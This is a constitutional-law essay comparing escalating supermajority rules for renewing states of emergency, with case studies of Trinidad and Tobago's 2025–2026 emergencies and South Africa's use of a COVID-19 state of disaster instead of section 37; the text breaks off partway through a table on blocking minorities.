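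Ackerman's reply deals mostly with pressure from the crowd. A split along party lines is a different problem, and political experience may well make it worse. Tribe and Gudridge add that even if such pressures did not change the result, they could spoil the display of careful deliberation that is meant to reassure the public.

### The same crisis under rival rules

A legislature that wanted to limit emergencies could also require repeated simple majorities, demand the same supermajority every time, or set an absolute time limit. Ackerman found examples of each in the constitutions he surveyed in 2004. Portugal's required a new vote every 15 days, except in war, and Turkey's allowed extensions of up to four months each. Neither raised the threshold for later votes. Hungary's required a two-thirds vote to begin an emergency.

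Germany's Basic Law also required a two-thirds vote of the Bundestag and the consent of the upper house to enter the "state of defence" meant for an armed attack. Once declared, it would last until majorities in both chambers voted to end it. This nearly reverses Ackerman's rule, since it makes the emergency hard to start and easy to continue.

In Poland, the president could declare an emergency on the cabinet's recommendation for up to 90 days, and it could be extended only once, by up to 60 days. The Sejm, the more powerful chamber of parliament, could annul the emergency and had to approve the extension.

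Imagine a single chamber of 100 members, all present, in which the governing coalition has 56 seats. Terrorists attack on 1 March 2027 and the government declares an emergency the same day. The facts are unclear at first, so only 63 members support the emergency on 8 March. As evidence of a wider network emerges, support rises to 74 on 8 May, and it is 72 on 8 July. The table compares two endings. In one, the police break up the network by August and only the coalition still supports the emergency. In the other, the police discover in late July that a second cell is at large with explosives, and 85 members support renewal on 8 September.

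| Rule | The danger passes | A second cell is at large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority every two months | Continues for as long as the coalition wants | Continues |
| Two-thirds at every vote | Fails on 8 March | Fails on 8 March, but could pass later |
| 90 days, then one 60-day extension | Ends on 29 July | Ends on 29 July |
| Simple majority, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent | Ends on 8 September | Continues until at least 8 November |

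Requiring only a simple majority for each renewal fails when the danger has passed, because the coalition can keep renewing the emergency without anyone else's votes. The fixed two-thirds rule fails in March, when the police know least and the powers might be most useful. The escalating rule works better in both endings, although if the danger passes, the emergency lasts about six weeks longer than it would under the Polish limit.

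The example favours the escalating rule partly because the first vote is close. Ackerman himself expects Congress to rally behind the president after any massive attack. If the first vote were 99–1, a fixed rule of 80 per cent would also let the emergency begin. If support then fell to 90, 82 and 75 per cent at later votes, both rules would end the emergency on the same day, and the 60 and 70 per cent stages would have had no effect. A low first threshold matters more after a smaller or more ambiguous attack, or when the opposition distrusts the government from the start. But in those cases one might also want the first vote to be harder to win.

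The Polish limit is a more serious alternative because it does not depend on how anyone votes in the sixth month, so an opposition too timid to refuse renewal cannot prolong the emergency past the limit. Ackerman thinks the limit reflects Poland's experience of a long emergency in the 1980s, and he values its focus on how emergencies end. He objects that a rigid limit takes no account of events and that governments may be tempted to break it. This objection applies to the second ending above, where a government that obeyed the law would lose its powers while the police were still looking for the explosives.

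An absolute limit may also help the attackers. Tribe and Gudridge complained that terrorists could learn from a published timetable how long to wait before the government's powers expired. Ackerman answered that they could learn from his statute only how large a majority each renewal needed, and would struggle to guess when a renewal would fail. His answer works for a rising threshold but not for the Polish limit, under which anyone could work out the last possible day in advance.

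Ackerman's claim that governments will break a rigid limit is weaker than he suggests. The Roman dictators he admires also had a rigid limit, and by his own account none of the ninety or so broke it. He can fairly reply that they were temporary replacements, while modern leaders expect long careers. But in that case the danger of a rigid limit comes from who holds the powers, and a president who would ignore a fixed date might also ignore a vote of 79 to 21.

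## Constitutions that raise the majority at renewal

Kenya, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago have escalating supermajority rules in their constitutions; the United States has never had one. Each of the three raises the threshold only once, and none reaches the 80 per cent that Ackerman proposed.

| | Kenya, article 58 | South Africa, section 37 | Trinidad and Tobago, sections 9 and 10 | Ackerman's proposal |
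|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the first vote | 14 days | 21 days | 15 days | 1 week, or up to 2 if the legislature is not sitting |
| First extension | Two-thirds | Majority | Simple majority, until extensions total six months | Simple majority |
| Later extensions | Three-quarters | 60 per cent | Three-fifths | 60, then 70, then 80 per cent |
| Share of what | All members | All members | Votes cast at first, all members later | Not specified |
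| Chambers that vote | One | One | One at first, both later | Both, in the United States |
| Longest single extension | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2 or 3 months at first, then 2 |
| Effect of a new declaration | Text does not say | Text does not say | Count starts again | Threshold falls only gradually |

Trinidad and Tobago's constitution raised the majority at renewal at least 17 years before South Africa's 1996 constitution, which Ackerman thought was the first to do so. Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document database, has a copy of the *Constitution of the Republic of Trinidad and Tobago* with amendments up to 1979, and that copy contains both stages of the rule.

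### How long each rule lets an emergency last

Kenya's rule is the hardest to satisfy at the first extension. Under the text published by the Kenya Law Reform Commission (KLRC), a declaration lapses after 14 days unless two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly vote to extend it. Every later extension needs three-quarters. In a 100-seat chamber, 34 members could block the first extension and 26 could block any later one.

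Kenya's rule lacks most of the appeal of an escalating rule. A government with a narrow majority can act at once, but only for two weeks. In the earlier example of the 1 March attack, the emergency had 63 votes out of 100 at first, so Kenya's rule would have ended it in mid-March, well before Ackerman's 45 to 60 days of detention were over.

South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago, have the opposite weakness. Their first extension is easy to win, but the threshold then rises only to 60 per cent, which many governments can reach with their own members and a small allied party. The next table shows how long an emergency could last if support never changed. It assumes that every member attends, that both chambers split the same way where both vote, and that Ackerman's first approval lasts two months.

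| Steady support | Kenya | South Africa | Trinidad and Tobago | Ackerman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 14 days | 3 months and 21 days | 6 months and 15 days | 2 months and 1 week |
| 65 per cent | 14 days | No limit | No limit | 4 months and 1 week |
| 72 per cent | 2 months and 14 days | No limit | No limit | 6 months and 1 week |
| 78 per cent | No limit | No limit | No limit | 6 months and 1 week |

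Ackerman's claim that the final majority cannot last might hold for the 75 per cent required in Kenya as well as for the 80 per cent he proposes. It is much weaker for the 60 per cent required in South Africa and in Trinidad and Tobago, because a coalition that won 60 per cent of the seats at the last election may keep them until the next one. The rules in these two countries therefore mainly restrain governments with narrow majorities.

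### Counting renewals or counting months

Kenya and South Africa raise the required majority after the first extension, however short it was. Trinidad and Tobago raises it once the extensions add up to six months. Legislators who grant a short first extension to keep a close watch on the government therefore face the higher requirement sooner in Kenya and South Africa, but not in Trinidad and Tobago.

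Suppose Kenya's president declares an emergency on 1 March 2027. If a wary National Assembly extends it by only two weeks, the government will need the votes of three-quarters of the members by the end of the month to extend it again. If the Assembly grants the full two months, the government will not need those votes until mid-May. The government therefore has a good reason to ask for the maximum at the first extension, and members who expect the danger to last may feel they have to agree.

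Trinidad and Tobago's rule does not penalize the House of Representatives for granting short extensions. The House could grant six one-month extensions, each by a simple majority, and reconsider the evidence every time. In practice, recent governments have asked for three months and the House has agreed.

The text also allows a simple majority of the House to end an emergency at any time by revoking the proclamation. This is of limited use to the opposition, since the government normally controls that majority, but it would matter if some of the government's own members changed their minds.

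However, if two-thirds of all members of both chambers declare that subversion threatens the country's democratic institutions, a period of emergency exists for as long as that resolution is in force. Section 10 sets no expiry date for the resolution, so a government with two-thirds of both chambers could avoid renewal votes altogether. A period of emergency also exists automatically while the country is at war.

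Both countries allow emergencies to be declared on broader grounds than Ackerman does. Kenya allows a declaration for war, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or "other public emergency", if the declaration is necessary. Trinidad and Tobago's list includes action, or an immediate threat of action, on a scale likely to endanger public safety. A government there that wanted to declare a new emergency could therefore cite a new threat, while under Ackerman's rule it would usually have to wait for another major attack.

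Kenya relies more on its judges to review the grounds for an emergency. Article 58 lets the Supreme Court rule on the declaration, each extension, and any resulting law or action. The government cannot use the emergency to protect officials from liability for unlawful acts. In Trinidad and Tobago, emergency regulations can override constitutional rights unless someone shows that the regulations are not reasonably justifiable in the circumstances. Detainees can ask an independent tribunal to review their cases, but only once every six months, and the authority that ordered the detention can usually ignore the tribunal's recommendations.

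### Trinidad and Tobago's emergencies since 2011

Three constitutions are too few to test statistically whether a rising threshold shortens emergencies. Countries that adopt one may differ in other ways that affect how long emergencies last, such as the strength of their courts. Studying what a government does as it approaches the higher threshold is more useful, and governments in Trinidad and Tobago have come close to it.

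Emergencies used to be rare in Trinidad and Tobago. The *Appellants' Written Case*, filed in a challenge to the 2011 emergency before the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the country's final court of appeal, lists earlier emergencies in 1970, 1971 and 1990. In August 2011 the president, acting on the cabinet's advice, declared another. The House extended it to 5 December, according to the court's *Precis* in the same case.

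The next table lists four of the emergencies since 2011 and the date on which each would have needed three-fifths of both chambers to continue. It counts the day of the declaration as the first of the 15 days, as the Attorney General's office explained in Caribbean Broadcasting Corporation's *Trinidad and Tobago state of emergency remains in effect until June 17* (2026).

| Start | End | Last day possible on simple majorities |
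|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2011 | 5 December 2011 | 4 March 2012 |
| 30 December 2024 | Spring 2025 | 13 July 2025 |
| 18 July 2025 | 31 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 |
| 3 March 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

None of the four emergencies reached the stage at which renewal requires a three-fifths majority. The first two ended months before it. The other two, both under Prime Minister Kamla Persad-Bissessar, lasted almost exactly as long as simple majorities could extend them, with only 30 days between them.

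These were legally distinct emergencies. The July 2025 emergency began with a new presidential proclamation (Republic of Trinidad and Tobago, *Legal Notice No. 248 of 2025*, 2025), as did its successor in March 2026. The House approved the first extension of the March emergency by 26 votes to 12, citing the simple-majority rule (Trinidad and Tobago Parliament, *Extension of state of public emergency*, 2026). In June it approved another extension, also by a simple majority (Trinidad Guardian, *SOE extended to September after midnight vote*, 2026).

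*Trinidad and Tobago ends long state of emergency*, an Associated Press report carried by Hindustan Times, described a single measure that began in December 2024 and was extended several times, although the count towards the higher threshold had restarted twice. Residents may well have experienced it as one long emergency, since the country had spent roughly 16 of the previous 20 months under emergency rule.

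Opposition politicians raised the problem before the second extension. Samaroo (2026), in *Opposition, Panday raise alarm as Government seeks SoE extension*, reports that Marvin Gonzales, chairman of the People's National Movement, said his party was watching whether the government would end the emergency in September and then declare a new one. The party warned that a government could use this loophole to keep emergency powers for years. Gonzales also questioned whether the constitution's framers had meant such powers for everyday crime. The prime minister dismissed the criticism and mocked the party's lawyers.

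Both emergencies ended just as the simple-majority period ran out, when the government did not have the votes for a third three-month extension. That gave it a strong reason to stop, though a government that extends an emergency three months at a time will tend to stop at the end of a block anyway. It is also possible that both emergencies ended because the danger had passed. In September 2026 Persad-Bissessar told Parliament that the threats against law enforcement had been "substantially reduced", and she said publicly that the country could not live under perpetual emergencies. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if the danger had subsided at that point both times.

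### Why the Senate mattered more than the percentage

The 26 members who voted for the March extension were already more than three-fifths of the House's 41 elected members. If the rule had raised only the required percentage and left the decision with the House, the government could have kept renewing the emergency with its own votes.

The government's difficulty was the Senate, which takes no part in the early votes. The Senate has 31 members, including its presiding officer, so three-fifths is 19. The governing party holds 16 seats, the opposition holds six, and independents appointed by the president hold nine. The government therefore needed at least three independents, or four if the presiding officer did not vote.

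Adding a second chamber worked here because its membership does not depend on the House election. Where the same party controls both chambers, a second vote adds much less. Unlike the opposition Ackerman had in mind, the independents do not hope to replace the government, so they may be less tempted to demand concessions for their votes. However, no constituents elected them to defend civil liberties.

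The prospect of needing those senators does not seem to have made the emergency milder. Between March and September 2026 the authorities arrested 5,802 people and charged 3,552 of them, according to ABC Color's *Finaliza el estado de emergencia en Trinidad pero preparan nuevas medidas* (2026), which left 2,250, or 39 per cent, without charges when the emergency ended. The restraint Ackerman expected is unlikely if the government plans to let the emergency lapse, or to declare another, before it needs anyone else's support.

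The emergency may also have affected political opposition. Mickela Panday, who leads the small Patriotic Front party, argued in June that the government was seeking the extension to silence dissent. She pointed to the 15 "no-protest zones" it announced on the day of a demonstration outside the office of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The zones resemble the bans on public gatherings that Ackerman wanted to rule out, though her accusation doesn't prove the government's motive.

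Trinidad and Tobago's emergencies also fit poorly with his assumption that the need for special powers fades, because they responded to gang violence, which is chronic. Samaroo reports that Randy Seepersad, a criminologist, thinks violent crime, burglary and larceny tend to fall during emergencies and rise again afterwards. If he is right, the case for declaring another emergency may grow as soon as one ends. Police figures are consistent with some benefit but hard to interpret. Killings fell from a record 624 in 2024 to 369 in 2025, but the country was under emergency rule for part of both years, though for far longer in 2025. There were 255 killings by mid-September 2026, against 268 in the same period of 2025.

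### What would have stopped the restart

Ackerman's step-down rule addresses the gap between January and March. Under a version with Trinidad and Tobago's own thresholds, a government that let an emergency lapse when the three-fifths stage began would have needed three-fifths of both chambers for a new one during the next three months. The March 2026 emergency would have fallen within that period. The president could still have declared it, but the government would have needed votes from some independent senators to extend it beyond the first 15 days.

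The authorities said intelligence reports had warned of criminal networks operating inside and outside the prisons, which might have persuaded an independent senator. A step-down rule would have made the government show the evidence to someone outside its own party. It would also have let 13 senators refuse emergency powers even if the threat was real, a weakness it shares with Ackerman's version.

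By September the government was looking for another way to keep some of the powers. It had already proposed a law to let the authorities designate high-crime areas, run joint police and military operations there and impose curfews. Under section 13 of the constitution, a law that openly overrides protected rights needs three-fifths of all members of each chamber, the same majority as a long emergency. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate, where some members thought it gave the prime minister too much power. The government then rewrote it so that it would need only a simple majority.

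The new version came before the Senate about a week after the emergency ended. According to the Trinidad Guardian's *Special Operations Bill passed after Senate deadlock* (2026), 15 government senators voted for it, and the six opposition senators and nine independents voted against. The Senate's presiding officer, Wade Mark, broke the tie in the government's favour. Nizam Mohammed, a former Speaker of the House, accepted that Mark had the right to do so, but objected that by convention the presiding officer should not change the law when the chamber has failed to approve the change. He said that earlier 15–15 votes had usually left things as they were.

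In November the government used the new law in Maloney, a housing development, the first use to draw wide attention. The president cited the threat of gang warfare and mass casualties there, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *President outlines critical security threats behind Special Operations order* (2026). An order covering one estate is much narrower than a national emergency, so the three-fifths rule may have pushed the government towards narrower powers. But the government obtained those powers without persuading any opposition or independent senator, and it could still declare a national emergency. Two days after the last emergency ended, Persad-Bissessar said she would not hesitate to declare another if serious threats returned, the Trinidad Guardian's *PM warns* (2026) reports.

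## South Africa's section 37 and the COVID-19 state of disaster

South Africa's escalating supermajority rule applies only to a declared state of emergency, and the government did not declare one for COVID-19. In March 2020 a cabinet minister instead used an ordinary statute to declare a national "state of disaster", which she kept in force until April 2022. Her regulations closed schools and confined people to their homes, but the statute did not give the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, a vote on whether they should continue.

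### What section 37 requires

Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution allows a declaration of emergency only when war, invasion, general insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. A deadly epidemic could threaten the life of the nation without making a declaration necessary to restore peace and order, if the public stayed calm.

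The declaration must also be made under an Act of Parliament. That Act began as the Parliament of South Africa's *State of Emergency Bill* (1997), which lets the president declare an emergency by proclamation and make regulations to deal with it. The regulations cannot impose prison terms longer than three years, create new kinds of compulsory military service, or change the laws on elections or Parliament's sittings.

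A declaration cannot apply retroactively, and it lasts 21 days. The Assembly can then extend it by up to three months at a time, but only after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of members, which is 201 in the present 400-seat Assembly. Every later extension needs at least 60 per cent of members, or 240. Therefore, 200 members can block the first extension and 161 can block any later one, by voting against it or staying away.

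The 1997 law lets the Assembly cancel all or part of any emergency regulation without ending the emergency, a check that the constitution does not require. Ackerman wanted only a single vote on all the powers together, but South Africa has both that kind of vote and votes on individual regulations.

Any competent court can rule on the validity of the declaration, of each extension, and of anything the government does as a result. Emergency laws can override the Bill of Rights only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and they must be consistent with the country's obligations under international law. Parliament cannot shield officials from liability for unlawful acts.

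Even in an emergency, section 37 protects the rights to life and human dignity entirely. It also protects parts of other rights, including the bans on torture, slavery and racial discrimination and most of the right to a fair trial. Freedom of expression, assembly and movement are not on its list of protected rights. A government could therefore ban a newspaper or a rally if it persuaded the courts that the emergency strictly required it, whereas Ackerman's plan would forbid both bans.

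Section 37's rules on detention without trial are stricter than those Bruce Ackerman proposed. The state must tell a relative or friend of the detainee about the detention, publish the detainee's name and place of detention within five days, and allow visits from a doctor and a lawyer. A court must review the detention within 10 days and release the detainee unless continued detention is necessary to restore peace and order. The detainee can then ask for another review every 10 days. These protections do not cover foreigners detained because of an international armed conflict.

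### From two-thirds to 60 per cent

Section 37 was partly a reaction to the emergencies of the apartheid era. In June 1986 the government declared a nationwide emergency. Each declaration could last at most 12 months, so the government issued a new one every year until 1990. The police detained tens of thousands of people without trial, and emergency regulations gave officials legal immunity.

The interim constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993), in force from April 1994, already contained most of the present safeguards for detainees. It also limited a declaration to 21 days and each extension to three months. But every extension, including the first, needed two-thirds of all members, or 267 votes. Some popular guides still give two-thirds as the current requirement, but that figure comes from the interim text, which the 1996 constitution replaced.

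South Africa thus moved from a fixed supermajority rule to an escalating one, which made emergencies easier to extend at every stage. The African National Congress (ANC), which has led every government since 1994, held 252 seats when the 1996 constitution was written. To extend an emergency, it would have needed 15 votes from other parties under the interim rule and none under the new one.

The usual argument for a low first threshold does not explain why the later threshold was also lowered. At least one party wanted a higher threshold. A drafting paper in the archive of We the People SA records that the Pan Africanist Congress proposed an initial 14 days and extensions of up to 60 days, each with the support of two-thirds of all members.

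### How the Disaster Management Act works

The Disaster Management Act of 2002 gives the main decisions to the minister responsible for provincial and local government. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026) sets out the procedure. A disaster is an event that causes or threatens death, disease, damage or serious disruption on a scale that the people affected cannot handle with their own resources. The National Disaster Management Centre must first classify it as a national disaster. The minister can then declare a national state of disaster if existing laws and plans are inadequate or other special circumstances justify it.

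The minister can issue regulations after consulting the cabinet member responsible for the subject. Many of the permitted subjects are ordinary disaster relief, such as releasing government supplies, setting up temporary shelters and repairing communications. The minister can also take more intrusive measures, including controlling the movement of people and goods, restricting the sale of alcohol and taking "other steps" needed to contain the disaster. All these powers can be used only as far as necessary for purposes such as protecting the public and dealing with the effects of the disaster.

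A state of disaster lapses after three months unless the minister extends it by published notice, one month at a time. *Law and Emergencies* (Gimpelson, Karavokkyris and colleagues, 2016), a comparative survey of emergency legislation, found no limit on the number of extensions. Parliament keeps its general duty to oversee the executive, so its committees can summon and question ministers. But the Act does not require the Assembly to approve the declaration, the regulations or the extensions, and gives it no special power to cancel them.

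Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the minister at the time, declared the COVID-19 state of disaster on 15 March 2020, and the lockdown began on 26 March. Under her regulations, people had to stay at home, schools closed, and public gatherings stopped. The government restricted public transport and the sale of alcohol, and for a time banned the sale of hot cooked food. Another minister's directions restricted which clothes, shoes and bedding shops could sell. From the end of April, the government eased or tightened the rules according to five alert levels.

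The state of disaster ended at midnight on 4 April 2022, after almost 25 months. The first three months were automatic and each extension added one month, so lasting that long took 22 extensions, each of which the minister could make by notice.

### The government's reasons

In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024), the Supreme Court of Appeal summarises the government's argument that a state of disaster and a state of emergency are different in kind. The government argued that a state of emergency is for the direst circumstances, when the life of the nation is in danger and the state has to restore peace and order, whereas a disaster may threaten many lives without disturbing peace and order. On this view, declaring a state of emergency in March 2020 might have been unlawful.

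The government also said that a state of emergency is meant to suspend the normal constitutional order, whereas a state of disaster leaves it intact. South African law distinguishes between limiting a right and derogating from it. Under section 36 of the constitution, the state can limit most rights at any time if it shows that the limit is reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society. The state can derogate from a right only in a state of emergency, when it can defend a measure that fails the section 36 test by showing that the emergency strictly requires it.

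The difference is clearest in detention without trial. In normal times, a court would almost certainly refuse to let the police hold people for weeks without charge. In an emergency, the government could argue that it had no other way to restore order. The COVID-19 regulations had to pass the ordinary test, and the courts could strike down any that failed.

The difference is probably smaller for pandemic measures. If a court rejected a ban on outdoor exercise because a narrower rule would have worked just as well, the government would struggle to show that an emergency strictly required the ban. Declaring an emergency would have given the government an additional defence, but it is unclear how many lockdown rules would have needed it.

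### What the courts decided

Opponents challenged the arrangement in several court cases. The Freedom Front Plus, a small conservative party, argued that the Act gave the minister unrestricted powers and left out the parliamentary control that section 37 requires in an emergency. In July 2020 the High Court in Pretoria dismissed the case as based on a misconception, according to DFA, a newspaper in Kimberley. The judges reasoned that the constitution provides for special votes during an emergency because an emergency permits departures from the constitution. They thought ordinary oversight was enough for a state of disaster because it permits no such departures.

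The Helen Suzman Foundation, a think tank that often litigates on constitutional questions, argued that Parliament and the cabinet had a duty to take back their powers by passing a law specifically for COVID-19. It did not ask the court to strike down the Act. It accepted, as Politicsweb's *Helen Suzman Foundation approaches the Constitutional Court* (2020) reported in May, that a sudden threat might have justified giving one minister so much power at first, but argued that this could not continue.

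This was close to Ackerman's argument that the case for exceptional powers weakens with time. The High Court rejected it in October 2020, holding that the Act and its regulations dealt adequately with the pandemic and that Parliament had no duty to pass further legislation, according to a statement by the Parliament of South Africa. In December the same court refused permission to appeal and found that the Act was not confined to short disasters, according to another statement by the Parliament of South Africa (2020). The Supreme Court of Appeal also refused permission, according to the Helen Suzman Foundation's case file.

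The longest case came from the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition party. It asked the courts to add a clause to the Act that would let the Assembly cancel a declaration, an extension or any regulation. The DA objected that the Act did not oblige the minister to submit to any of the meetings and consultations that had taken place, and that Parliament could not overrule her afterwards. It did not claim that Parliament had done nothing during the pandemic.

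The DA lost 2–1 in the High Court in 2021, 4–1 in the Supreme Court of Appeal in 2024 and 6–3 in the Constitutional Court in February 2026. The appeal judges gave several reasons for thinking the minister's powers narrow enough, including that a declaration lasts only three months, which is a weak reason given that this one had lasted 25 months. They also thought that Parliament's slow procedures would delay an urgent response. This is true of passing a bill, but the DA wanted the Assembly to be able to cancel measures after they had taken effect, which would not have delayed them.

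The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) describes a split among the nine judges. Justice Leona Theron, writing for the majority, relied on the distinction between limitation and derogation. She found that the constitution does not oblige Parliament to keep a veto over regulations. Section 37 does not require one even in a state of emergency, which is more drastic than a state of disaster, so the DA was asking for more control over disasters than the constitution requires over emergencies. Parliament may write a veto into the Act, but the DA had failed to persuade it to do so and could not get one from the judges instead.

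Justice Zukiswa Tshiqi, in dissent, agreed that the state of disaster was not a disguised state of emergency. But she found that disaster regulations could affect rights in similar ways, and that Parliament had delegated too much power without keeping a means of controlling it. Committees had met and members had asked questions, but disagreeing with the minister would have had no effect. She would have given the Assembly an interim power to approve or reject the regulations.

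Theron's comparison with section 37 is sound for individual regulations, because the Assembly's power to cancel emergency regulations comes from the 1997 statute. It does not work for extensions, because section 37 requires the Assembly to vote on each one. The DA had also asked for a say on extensions.

Even so, the DA's clause would have been much weaker than an escalating rule. It would have let a state of disaster continue unless the Assembly passed a resolution against it, whereas an emergency under section 37 ends unless enough members vote to continue it. The ANC had 230 of the 400 seats, so the opposition could not have passed such a resolution without votes from ANC members.

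### Bypass or milder course

The best case for the government is that it chose the less dangerous of two legal tools. It gained no emergency power to derogate from the Bill of Rights or detain people without trial. It had to justify each restriction in court, and Theron noted that it failed to do so in numerous cases. Parliament could still question ministers, amend the Act and remove the government. If the government had declared an emergency to satisfy its critics, it would have gained powers it did not need to fight a virus, and might have made it easier for a later government to declare one for a worse reason.

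One objection to using a state of disaster is that a person confined to the house gains little from knowing that the state has limited the right to free movement and not derogated from it. Section 37 requires the Assembly to vote repeatedly to keep restrictions on this scale in place under a state of emergency, yet a single minister kept them going for two years. Courts are only a partial substitute for those votes. Tshiqi pointed out that litigation is slow and expensive, and that a restriction may end before a court can rule on it. Judges also decide whether a measure is lawful, and a lawful measure can still be unwise or unnecessary.

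The courts ruled on the Freedom Front Plus's case within four months of the declaration. The DA waited almost six years for a final ruling, which came nearly four years after the state of disaster ended.

The government has the stronger argument about March 2020, because the peace-and-order condition was a real obstacle and the country had only days to respond to a poorly understood disease. Its case is weaker for 2021. By then Parliament had had enough time to write a pandemic law or require votes on extensions, neither of which would have suspended any rights. The distinction between limitation and derogation explains why a state of disaster needs fewer safeguards against extreme measures, but not why the Assembly should have less control over how long restrictions last.

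The government may not have chosen the Act to avoid the votes. Sources from the time give legal and practical reasons for the choice, and an Act designed for disasters was a natural choice during an epidemic.

### If the government had used section 37

If the president had declared an emergency on 15 March 2020, the first 21 days would have run out on about 5 April, ten days into the lockdown. For the emergency to last as long as the state of disaster did, the Assembly would first have had to hold a public debate and approve an extension by that date, with at least 201 members voting in favour.

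If each extension lasted the full three months, the government would then have needed 240 votes seven times: in July and October 2020; January, April, July and October 2021; and January 2022. The last approval would have expired on about 5 April 2022, almost exactly when the state of disaster ended.

The next table shows how many seats the ANC won at each election and how far that total was above or below each threshold. The last column uses the interim constitution's two-thirds rule for comparison.

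| Election | ANC seats (of 400) | Majority of members (201) | 60 per cent (240) | Two-thirds (267) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 252 | +51 | +12 | −15 |
| 1999 | 266 | +65 | +26 | −1 |
| 2004 | 279 | +78 | +39 | +12 |
| 2009 | 264 | +63 | +24 | −3 |
| 2014 | 249 | +48 | +9 | −18 |
| 2019 | 230 | +29 | −10 | −37 |
| 2024 | 159 | −42 | −81 | −108 |

For section 37's first 22 years, the ANC could have renewed a state of emergency without votes from other parties, provided its own members turned up. The election of May 2019 changed this, ten months before the pandemic. Under the interim rule, the ANC would have needed other parties' votes in every parliament except the one elected in 2004.

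In 2020 the ANC could have won the first extension alone but would have been ten votes short at each of the next seven. The other parties had 170 seats, nine more than they needed to block an extension, so almost all of their members would have had to withhold support to block one. The government could have made up the difference with votes from the DA (84 seats), the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing party (44 seats), or the Inkatha Freedom Party (14 seats).

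With so many possible partners, the government would probably have won the first 60 per cent vote in July 2020. By late 2021 the result would have been harder to predict. The government might have won support by dropping the rules that people found most arbitrary, such as those on clothing. But a party that wanted a stricter lockdown could have demanded one in return for its votes. Ackerman expected the need for extra votes to make emergencies milder, but whether it does depends on which party supplies them.

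Attendance would have been a problem too. In June 2022, when the Assembly voted on a bill about this subject, only 155 of the 230 ANC members voted. The government's side won with 182 votes, which was 70 per cent of those cast but under 46 per cent of all members. With the same turnout, even the first extension of an emergency would have failed, because it needs a majority of all members. The party could have brought in more members for a vote it was in danger of losing, though less easily during a lockdown.

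### The bill that would have copied the rule

That vote was on a proposal by Pieter Groenewald, the leader of the Freedom Front Plus, to bring section 37's thresholds into disaster law. The Government Gazette's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (2020) would have applied section 37's time limits, majorities and public debates to national states of disaster. Provincial legislatures and municipal councils would have voted on their own disasters under the same rule. The Assembly could also have cancelled individual regulations.

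HeraldLIVE's *New bill seeks to limit Dlamini-Zuma's power on the state of disaster* (2021) reported that Dlamini-Zuma opposed the bill. The responsible committee rejected it in March 2022 with votes from the ANC and the EFF. In the statement *ConCourt will now have to check government's lockdown powers* (2022), Brink, the DA's spokesman on the subject, complained that most public submissions had favoured reform.

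The committee's majority thought the bill would violate the separation of powers, because declaring and extending a state of disaster is the executive's job (Parliament of South Africa, 2022). This was a poor argument, because section 37 itself gives the Assembly the power to extend emergencies, and the Constitutional Court's majority later said that Parliament could include a veto in the Act. The committee's other reason, that existing oversight was sufficient, was at least a judgement Parliament was entitled to make.

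On 2 June 2022, two months after the state of disaster had ended, the Assembly refused by 182 votes to 78 to take the bill further (Parliament of South Africa, *Minutes of Proceedings of National Assembly*, 2022). The majority consisted of the ANC, 25 members of the EFF and the two members of Good, a small party. The EFF's votes suggest that it might also have helped the government extend an emergency, although a party can prefer to leave the Act unchanged without supporting a particular lockdown.

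After a flood, a state of disaster may do little more than release supplies and speed up purchasing for road repairs, which can take many months. Under the bill, 161 members could have ended even such a state of disaster at the second extension. A better version would have applied the rising threshold only to regulations that restrict rights, and let the minister extend the rest. Tshiqi's proposed remedy was closer to this because it concerned the regulations, though it would have needed only an ordinary vote.

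### States of disaster since 2022

The government has continued to use the Act. In February 2023 it declared two states of disaster, one over floods and the other over the electricity shortage, which had caused years of rolling blackouts. Acts Online, which tracks South African legislation, dates the electricity regulations to 27 February and the notice ending that state of disaster to 5 April.

Neither situation closely resembled the emergencies that section 37 describes, and a government could hardly have claimed that a shortage of generating capacity made it necessary to restore peace and order. This supports the view that the Act has its own purpose and is not merely a way to avoid votes. But the electricity shortage was also a long-standing planning failure, and the Act let a minister treat it as a disaster without asking the Assembly.

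After the 2024 election, the ANC needed other parties' votes to extend a state of emergency, even for the first time. It formed a coalition that year with the DA, which had won 87 seats, giving the two parties 246 seats, six more than the 60 per cent threshold. The DA had spent years in court trying to give the Assembly more control over states of disaster, and it was now in a government that could renew a state of emergency without the opposition if the two parties voted together. The ruling of February 2026 left the Act unchanged, so in another pandemic the minister could again extend a state of disaster every month without a vote.

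## Blocking minorities and Jamaica's refused extensions

The main objection to an escalating supermajority rule is that it gives too much power to the minority. As the number of votes needed to block a renewal falls, a small group may be able to end powers that most of the legislature thinks necessary, or demand concessions unrelated to the emergency, such as a tax cut or a new road.

Jamaica is the closest thing to a real test of escalating supermajority requirements, although its two-thirds threshold does not rise with each renewal. Since 2018, its opposition has refused three times to supply the votes the government needed to extend states of emergency.

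### Obstruction, bargaining and disagreement

An opposition party might vote against renewal because it wants the government to fail, in which case it would vote no whatever the evidence. It might be willing to accept renewal but hold out for something in return. Or it might sincerely believe that the danger has passed or that the powers do more harm than good. The vote count doesn't show which motive the party had, and a blocked renewal ends the emergency in every case.

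The party's behaviour before the vote may be a better guide to its motives. A party that is bargaining will change its mind if the government offers it something in return. A sincere one may do so if the government produces better evidence or narrows the powers, while an obstructive one will find a new objection.

Some bargaining is desirable. If a party asks for faster court hearings for detainees in return for its votes, the need for votes is working roughly as Ackerman hoped. The objection is to demands unrelated to the emergency.

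### A chamber with three parties

Suppose a chamber has 100 seats. The governing party holds 55, and two opposition parties hold 30 and 15. Every member attends and votes with their party.

| Threshold | Government and party of 15 (70 votes) | Government and party of 30 (85 votes) | Opposition party that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Passes | Passes | None |
| 70 per cent | Passes with no vote to spare | Passes | None |
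| 80 per cent | Fails | Passes | Party of 30 |

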